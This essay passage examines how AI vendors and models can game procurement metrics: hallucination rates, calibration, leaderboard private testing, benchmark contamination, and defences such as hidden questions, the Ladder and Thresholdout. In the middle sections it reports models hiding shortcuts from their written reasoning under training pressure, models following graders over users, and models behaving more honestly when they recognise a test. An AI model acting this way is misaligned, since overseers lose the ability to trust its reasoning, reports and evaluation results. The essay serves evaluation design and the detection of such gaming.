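|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses freely | 600 | 240 | 160 | 60% | 36 |
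| Holds back | 500 | 60 | 440 | 12% | 44 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

If a contract named only the hallucination rate, a useless adviser that declines every question would rank first. Something close to this happened on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test, where MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. Its name suggests that it is a very small model, and small models store few facts, so it probably ranked first by declining to answer nearly every question.

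A model can lower its rate by withholding answers it would have got right. If the adviser that guesses freely withholds 100 of its 600 right answers but still gives all 240 wrong ones, its rate falls from 60% to 48%. Its net score also falls, as it should, from 36 to 26.

Net scoring also gives a model a sensible rule, which is to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. An answer with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) to the score on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. A test that counts only right answers rewards a guess at any probability above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that this kind of scoring leads models to guess, and compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. One, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini,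 declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Subtracting one point for each error is still a choice about how heavily to penalize errors, and that penalty may be wrong for a headquarters. Suppose a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good. The adviser that holds back then scores higher than the one that guesses when *c* is above about 0.56, and declining every question scores higher than both when *c* is above 8.3. If a wrong bridge limit does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the army shouldn't use any of the three for bridges. It would need an adviser that answers only when it is at least 91% sure.

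Late-2026 results show how much the choice of metric matters. The table combines figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Each model ran at its highest setting. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the others, counting partial answers as zero in the net score.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
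|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 220 |

At that time, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon on net score, and Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate, with 4%. Buyers who wanted a factually reliable model could have chosen any of the three, depending on which metric they used, even though all three metrics were calculated from the same answers. The metrics also disagree for newer releases. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but had a hallucination rate of 59%.

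These differences come from how readily each model answers, which a vendor can adjust. Leaked questions don't seem to explain them, since net scores on the public and private parts of the test differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

A lower rate can also reflect real progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A buyer that names both the rate and a minimum accuracy would reward such progress and reject the silent adviser.

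Adding the two measures together works less well. Artificial Analysis' overall index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. A model that declined every question would score 5 points, one more than a model that answered every question and got 40% right.

### Whether stated confidence carries information

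The army's contract calls for a confidence figure with each answer. A tester can compare that figure with how often the adviser is correct, which measures calibration, or with the adviser's consistency, which is how often it gives the same answer when asked again.

Whether the adviser's stated confidence matches its consistency is evidence about its honesty. If it claims to be 90% sure that a bridge carries 30 tons but gives that figure in only five of ten tries, its stated confidence contradicts its behavior. Giving 30 tons in nine of the ten would match the stated 90%, whether or not 30 tons is correct.

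Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, ran both comparisons on five models, including GPT-4. When asked to state their certainty as a number, the models were overconfident. Most of their figures fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. People express confidence in much the same way, so the models may have been imitating them. Factoring in how well repeated answers agreed reduced the overconfidence, but no method was best in every case, and all of them struggled on questions that need professional knowledge, as planning questions do. Current models are far more capable, so a buyer would have to repeat the experiment to know how they perform.

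Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model can learn to imitate humility, saying "I may be wrong" without becoming any less willing to assert things it doesn't know. Their argument is conceptual and they offer no measurements, but a tester can check for the problem by counting how often the model makes such assertions.

The planning adviser has 780 right answers and 220 wrong ones. If it attaches a caveat to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, officers will see 210 caveats. The caveats will be useful to them, because 63% of the answers with a caveat will be wrong, compared with 11% of those without one. If it attaches a caveat to every answer, 22% of the answers with a caveat will be wrong, which is its overall error rate.

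A similar check works on confidence figures. The tester repeatedly picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The score is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher stated confidence, with a tie counting as half. An adviser whose confidence carries no information scores 50% over many pairs, and one that always gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones scores 100%. The planning adviser as first delivered, with its groups at 55%, 75% and 95% confidence, scores 65%. If the vendor changes those figures to 64%, 71% and 89%, ECE drops from 0.070 to 0.01, but this score stays at 65% because the groups are still in the same order. If the vendor replaces them all with 78%, the score falls to 50%. A buyer that checks both ECE and this score can tell which change the vendor made.

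Some checks don't need an answer key. The tester can ask about a bridge that doesn't exist, or delete the fuel table from a question about fuel. If an adviser's stated confidence reflects its ability to answer, the adviser should become much less confident or decline. If it still gives a figure of 78%, that figure doesn't reflect whether it can answer the question.

When testers check consistency, they should reword the question rather than repeat it. A language model's output is usually partly random, and a vendor can turn the randomness down. The model will then give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and appear perfectly consistent. Changing the wording or the order of the facts makes consistency harder to fake.

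#### What makes users trust an answer

The army might also judge an adviser by asking officers how much they trust it, but users respond to features that have little to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations. Participants overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

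The same experiments suggest a remedy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, found that the effect of a hedge depends on its grammar. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person, as in the title, people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

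These findings point to a conflict of interest for vendors if the Pentagon funds AI tools according to how much people use them. A plain first-person admission of doubt helps officers most but may also lead them to turn to other sources. An impersonal caveat at the end of a long explanation would satisfy a clause that requires the adviser to acknowledge uncertainty, and officers would lose less trust in the vendor.

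### Training a model on the score

A vendor paid for a score may train its model directly to raise that score. Whether this makes the model better depends on exactly what earns the reward.

Developers often improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a confident guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well and subtracted a Brier penalty:

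$$R=y-(r-y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(r-p)^2$$

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, which maximizes the first term, and stating its true confidence, which makes the second term zero.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Suppose the adviser has two candidate limits for a bridge, one with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 20% chance. If it states its confidence honestly, the full reward averages 0.49 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so it gives the better answer. With the Brier penalty alone, it would lose an average of 0.21 on the first and 0.16 on the second, so training would push it toward the worse answer because it can be surer whether that one is right.

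Damani and colleagues found that their method improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. If a buyer named a score like the one used in this method and a vendor trained toward it, the buyer would get roughly what it wanted. The improvement on unfamiliar questions matters most, because procurement officers won't be asking the questions in benchmark X.

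Google reported a less encouraging result in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured honesty by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the reasoning had become a poorer record of what the model did.

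The two cases differ in what the grader could check. Damani and colleagues compared each confidence figure with whether the answer was right, so the model couldn't earn the reward by changing its wording alone. Google's accidental penalty applied to the model's account of its behavior, so the model could avoid it by leaving things out. For that reason, Google doesn't deliberately penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An army that set a maximum number of "deceptive statements" in an adviser's reasoning logs would give its vendor a reason to apply such a penalty deliberately.

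Training can also teach a model the more general skill of working out what the grader wants. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often.

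The run included no safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. One run of one model also can't show how common the tendency is. Still, the result suggests that a model could game an acceptance test without the vendor intending it. If heavy training on graded tasks makes a model attentive to graders, it may behave the same way in any test it can identify.

### Models that recognize a test

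An acceptance score predicts how an adviser will behave at headquarters only if it behaves the same way in both places. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may not. The arithmetic is simple. If the model lies in a share *u* of pressured cases in ordinary use and a share *v* when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share *d* of the test questions, the test will measure

$$L=(1-d)\,u+d\,v$$

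If an adviser lies to officers in 30% of such cases but never lies in a test it recognizes, and it recognizes 80% of the questions, its measured lie rate will be 6%. Running more questions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 6% more precise. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help either, because a question the model has never seen can still look like an exam question.

Højmark and colleagues' finding makes this more worrying. A model that follows its grader over its users is more likely to show a difference between the two rates if it has some clue to which of them it is dealing with. Benchmarks tend to be recognizable because their questions are tidy and self-contained, with one correct answer, while an officer's question may arrive halfway through a long conversation, misspelled and missing a map reference.

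MASK's designers tried to remove such clues. They avoided questions written by AI and names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe," because a model might take these as signs of a test in which its words would deceive nobody. The designers worried that the model might then lie more freely and appear less honest than it is. Recognizing a test can therefore bias an honesty score in either direction, so a buyer can't correct for it by assuming that real behavior is always worse.

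The army could estimate the bias by hiding test questions in ordinary staff work and comparing the results with those of the acceptance test. If the adviser lied on 6% of 200 acceptance questions and 25% of 200 similar questions hidden in staff work, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the adviser might have recognized the hidden questions too.

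## How AI vendors have behaved when scores mattered to sales

Most evidence on how AI vendors pursue scores comes from public leaderboards, where outsiders can sometimes compare the model that earned a score with the one customers get. A high rank helps vendors sell a model, but no contract pays them directly for it, so their incentive differs from the one the army's ECE requirement creates.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

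Chatbot Arena is a website run by the organization LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their contests:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

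Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about 2 million contests among 243 models on LMArena. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find out who was testing unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. LMArena published a score only for the version that a company released.

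Singh and colleagues then submitted one of their own models twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can explain the difference, as LMArena pointed out. But a company can still gain by keeping only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

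LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's conclusions.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private testing | Only a few favored companies knew they could test many variants | Any company may do so if there is capacity, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Gain from keeping the best variant | About 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
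| Gain from training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it does not represent the Arena |

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

The estimates of the gain differ partly because they measure different things. LMArena's figure seems to cover luck alone, like the earlier calculation for a vendor that picks the best of 27 advisers. In the simulation, the variants also differ in how much voters like them, by amounts that LMArena says the researchers chose arbitrarily. The paper also gives conflicting gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Neither reliably estimates Meta's gain, because Singh and colleagues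 never saw the scores of its 27 variants.

LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. That is reasonable if a buyer wants what Arena voters want, but an army may not. For example, an army needs the fuel table in a planning answer to be correct, and Arena voters seldom check it.

The independent AI researcher Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply ignored the main problem, that companies could test dozens of models and hide the losing scores. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the luck from the score, but buyers still won't see the discarded scores. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish all of them permanently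 and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the score belonged to a different version, which the public could not download. Meta had disclosed in fine print that it submitted an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality."

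LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In them, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder (2025). The version that Meta had released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta did not deny the substitution. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants." LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters, but LMArena's rules had not explicitly prohibited this. Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." In a government purchase, the fine print might protect a vendor much as the warning about gunpowder protected Colt, but a buyer who read only the headline score would still have been misled.

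A more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, spread as a rumor and remains unproven. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, flatly denied it and attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to technical problems in the early installations. In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder, which reported the interview, notes that LeCun was leaving to start his own company. His remark supports the charge of substitution and suggests it went beyond one leaderboard, but it does not establish that Meta trained on test questions.

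### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems on which other models had scored below 2%. The research group Epoch AI had built the benchmark from unpublished problems so that developers could not train on them. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which the public learned only when the company announced o3. A month later, the public learned that OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions.

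Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

The dispute began with an online post by an Epoch contractor, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized to them in a reply to the post and said the two organizations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Other commenters pointed out that the agreement still allowed OpenAI to run many experimental models on the benchmark and keep whatever raised the score.

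When Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, OpenAI had not said whether it used its access to Epoch's math benchmark in training o3. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own tests.

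Epoch published a result of about 10% for the released version of o3 in April 2025, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI had obtained its December figure of 25% with much more computing per question, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou said the company had also optimized the released model for cost and everyday usefulness, Candid.Technology reported. These differences could explain the whole gap without any leaked answers. But a customer who relied on the December figure would have expected a model better at these problems than the one on sale.

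Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provide a more direct test using later models. They compare scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on the rest. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

| Model | Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
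| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting," and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But the comparison is too small to rule out overfitting. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems, so the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, which is consistent with anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. In Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, perhaps because those were easier. Epoch could check whether they were easier by testing models from OpenAI's competitors, which have had access to neither group. The results would still reveal little about o3, which is a different model.

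Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they argue that arrangements like this one invalidate "the very idea of AI evaluation," because a benchmark with a held-out part can still provide useful evidence. They concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. The more practical lesson for a defense buyer is that a vendor may have owned the questions in an apparently independent test, and the tester may have signed a contract not to disclose it.

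### Why OpenAI dropped two coding tests

A benchmark can also become useless without any vendor trying to game it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and the tester tests the fix with checks hidden from the model. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and AI companies soon made it a standard part of their product announcements.

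OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In one problem, the tests rejected any fix that did not include a function with a particular name, even though the instructions never mentioned that name.

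Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and failed these would score about 84%. If a contract had required 90%, the easiest way to meet it would have been for the model to learn the answers.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the task. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

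OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task to see how far the problem extended. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem after seeing a short extract from its description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and its fix when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI did not accuse anyone of cheating. The problems came from public code that AI companies routinely train on. OpenAI had a commercial interest in which tests its customers rely on, but its evidence counted against its own model as well as its competitors'.

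OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some reject correct fixes, and others accept incomplete ones. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks.

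Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark. A vendor that misses a required score may therefore have a legitimate complaint about the test. A multi-year contract that names a benchmark also needs a way to replace it, because the benchmark may not last that long.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to detect concealed weapons, and hundreds of US schools have used them. In a February 2024 press release, Evolv said that testers including the UK's National Protective Security Authority had found its scanner highly effective. The BBC found that the authority does not do this type of testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

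Evolv changed the wording after talking to the authority, and then said that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the scanner using the authority's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, denied having validated it. A laboratory can follow a standard test procedure and report the results without judging whether the product is good enough. If a school's contract asks only for independent testing and doesn't specify a result, a vendor could meet the requirement even if its scanner did badly in the test.

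In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 5–0 to file a complaint against Evolv and a proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that Evolv made "false or unsupported claims" about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* describes one alleged failure in which a scanner missed a 7-inch knife used in a school stabbing.

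The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also prohibited the company from misrepresenting tests or their results. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

### Tests that do not match the product or its use

A sound test can mislead a buyer if the vendor sells a different product from the one tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that developers have not seen, but it lets developers submit prototypes. A police department that chooses a supplier by its NIST result may therefore receive software that NIST never tested.

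The British government has commissioned tests of particular systems. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* includes the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. A buyer can use the version number to check that the vendor has delivered what the laboratory tested.

Even the right version may fail under new conditions. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. The developers had trained it to find a single missile viewed at a slant. When it had to find several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. If it gave every answer that confidence, its ECE was 0.65, thirteen times the army's limit.

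Simpson blamed the training data. The program failed to generalize in the trial, and nothing in his account suggests that a vendor had gamed a test. The trial matters for procurement because the same program could have passed a calibration test that used only slanted images, whether or not its vendor was honest.

### Why government contracts reveal so little

None of these cases shows an AI vendor gaming a score that a government contract required. Evolv comes closest because schools bought its scanners, but the FTC's complaint concerned its advertising. The Pentagon's dispute with OpenAI over "minimal refusal rates" has produced no published score.

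There may be few such cases, since federal rules set no passing score for honesty. Government buyers can also require tests and records that a public leaderboard does not have.

But outsiders would struggle to detect a case if it existed. They uncovered the Llama 4 substitution within days because Meta had published both its documentation and the released model. With a military adviser, the questions, the scores and the model may all be classified or commercially confidential. A confidentiality agreement kept OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from many of the people writing the test, even though that benchmark was meant to inform the public.

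The lack of public cases would be reassuring only if gaming usually became public, which seems unlikely for classified purchases. Suppose that vendors gamed the required score in ten government contracts. If each case independently had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be an 82% chance that none did. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that none did would be only about one in 1,000.

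## Ways to make a named metric harder to game

The army can discourage gaming without detecting it by making real improvement the cheaper way to reach the required score. No single measure does this for every form of gaming. Hidden questions prevent memorization, for example, but don't stop a vendor from attaching the same confidence to every answer.

### Hidden questions that the buyer controls

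A held-out test works because a vendor can't train on questions it has never seen. The army would write its own planning questions, keep them from bidders, and run the adviser on them itself. It would also replace some of the questions each year in case they leak.

The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence want to do this on a large scale through a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes the March 2026 solicitation, which asked companies for two products. One is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any vendor's model, runs tests on it and scores the results. It has to work on classified systems and on air-gapped ones, which have no connection to outside networks. The other is a set of government-specific benchmarks, with a method for writing and maintaining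 them that addresses "gaming resistance."

The air gap is important for keeping questions secret. If the vendor hosts the adviser on its own servers, the army has to send the questions there, and the vendor can keep a copy, so the test is secret only the first time it is used. If the army runs the adviser on isolated machines, the questions stay on those machines, but the vendor has to give the army its model, which some AI companies may refuse to do.

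ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that bidders must set performance baselines with open models. These baselines could also help when test questions are rotated. A saved copy of an open model never changes, so if it scores five points lower on this year's questions than on last year's, this year's questions are probably harder.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the government wants to assess models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released," which would suit the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for delivering new models. The solicitation also covers trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, which would come closer to measuring whether an adviser improves plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the solicitation, does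 not appear to have announced a winner by early December, so it is not yet known how well the benchmarks resist gaming.

NIST already runs a smaller platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July (NIST, 2026). An outside organization supplies a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer models, and NIST tests them on the hidden data and publishes each model's name, score and margin of error. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

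AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video events, and cautions that results on them may not resemble results on other tasks. That evidence would not be enough for an army to buy a planning adviser. The army could perhaps supply its own planning questions, though NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase. A vendor that expected to do badly could also decline to take part.

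Writing hidden questions takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs two hours to write and check each one, 1,000 questions take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and replacing a quarter of them each year takes another 500 hours. A vendor can still train on the general style of the questions or hire someone who helped write them. Its model may also detect that it is being tested, and keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent that.

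### Limiting what a vendor learns from retests

Scores leak information even about secret questions, and a vendor that fails an acceptance test can usually fix the product and try again.

The simplest defense is for the tester to report only "pass" or "fail" and limit the number of attempts. Suppose any version of a bad adviser has a 2% chance of passing by luck. After each failure, the vendor learns only that the version failed, so it might as well have prepared all its later versions in advance. Five attempts therefore give it at most a 10% chance of a lucky pass. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general form of this argument, in which the risk depends on how many different sequences of replies the tester could give.

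The drawback is that an honest vendor told only "fail" doesn't learn what to improve. The army could reduce this problem by giving vendors a separate practice set with full results.

#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* offers a compromise for buyers that want to report scores. The tester reveals a score only if it beats the vendor's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and the vendor's best version scored 78%. If the next version scores 78.6%, the vendor sees 78% again. If it scores 80.2%, the vendor sees the score rounded to 80%. This way, the vendor can no longer combine tiny lucky gains.

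With *k* submissions and *n* hidden questions, and ignoring constants, the worst errors in the reported best score compare like this:

$$\text{ordinary leaderboard: at least }\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: at most }\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions matters far less under the Ladder because the error bound depends only on its logarithm. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k*/*n*), even if the vendor fixes all its submissions in advance.

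Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt attacked their Ladder leaderboard with random answer sheets on a test with 4,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard soon reported scores far above the true 50%, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as luck alone would produce. They also reran a Kaggle contest of 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, and only a few of the top ten entries changed places. The method therefore did little harm to honest contestants, at least in a contest where nobody had overfitted much.

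A contestant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. In procurement, resellers could act as the extra accounts. If ten companies each offer an adviser built on the same developer's model, the developer could collect feedback from all ten.

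#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, called Thresholdout, needs a public set of questions as well as a hidden one. For the army it would work like this:

1. The vendor submits a version of the adviser, and the army's software scores it on both sets.

2. If the two scores are close, the software reports the public score. The vendor learns only that the hidden score is similar.

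3. If the scores are far apart, the software reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

4. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

A vendor that doesn't overfit can ask a huge number of questions, because it rarely uses up the budget. Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 random examples, half of them hidden, with labels unrelated to the data, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. When an analyst used the hidden half directly, both to help choose 500 variables and to score the resulting model, the reported accuracy was above 63%, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

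The mathematical guarantees ask for much more data than the experiments did. Suppose the army wants to be 95% sure that its reported scores are within five points of the truth after a vendor has submitted 100 versions. Putting those figures into the published theorems gives these test sizes:

| Method | Hidden questions that guarantee it |
|---|---|
| Vendor fixes all 100 versions before seeing any score | about 1,700 |
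| Ladder, for the best score so far | about 280,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of 10 | about 55 million |

These are worst-case figures for a vendor that exploits all the feedback it gets, and the Thresholdout paper's own experiment used looser settings. But an army with 1,000 questions can't use either theorem to show that its scores are sound. It would do better to allow few retests and keep a fresh set of questions for the final one.

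Both methods also assume that the vendor sees the scores but not the hidden questions. A vendor that hosts the adviser and saves the questions bypasses both methods completely.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

If the army publishes some questions and hides others of the same kind, a lower score on the hidden ones is a warning sign. Suppose an adviser gets 92% on 500 public questions and 84% on 500 hidden ones. The standard error of the gap is

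$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{500}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{500}}\approx 0.0204$$

The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 points (1.96 standard errors either side). Luck with the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The adviser may score lower on the hidden questions because the vendor trained on the public ones, practiced their format or picked the variant that did best on them. But the hidden questions may also be harder, as happened when researchers remade ImageNet. The army could also have caused the gap by giving the adviser different instructions or less computing time on the hidden set.

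A comparison model helps separate these causes. An open model released before the public questions existed can't have trained on them. If it scores 80% on the public set and 75% on the hidden one, the hidden set is probably harder by about five points, which leaves only three points of the adviser's eight-point gap to explain. If all the errors are independent, the 95% interval for those three points runs from about −3.5 to 9.5. Because that interval includes zero, the army couldn't defend an accusation based on the gap, even though eight points looked like solid evidence.

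Because both models answer the same questions, some of the random variation cancels out and the real interval is probably narrower. More questions would narrow it further. The army would need about 1,800 questions on each of two equally hard tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap between them.

A vendor can respond by training on paraphrases of the public questions. In one of the contamination experiments, this raised both scores and left no gap. If the contract penalizes the gap itself, the vendor can also shrink it by making the adviser do worse on the public questions. The army can avoid this by basing payment on the hidden score and treating a large gap as a reason to ask for the vendor's records.

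### Scores that reward useful confidence

Keeping the test questions hidden doesn't fix a flawed metric, such as ECE used alone. The army could instead name the Brier score and require a minimum resolution.

That is better, but a vendor could still exploit it. Suppose the adviser always states 78% confidence, so its resolution is zero. If the vendor makes the adviser answer 50 of the 1,000 questions with nonsense at 0% confidence, it separates those wrong answers perfectly from the rest, and its resolution rises to 0.029. The table compares this trick with the versions of the adviser from earlier sections.

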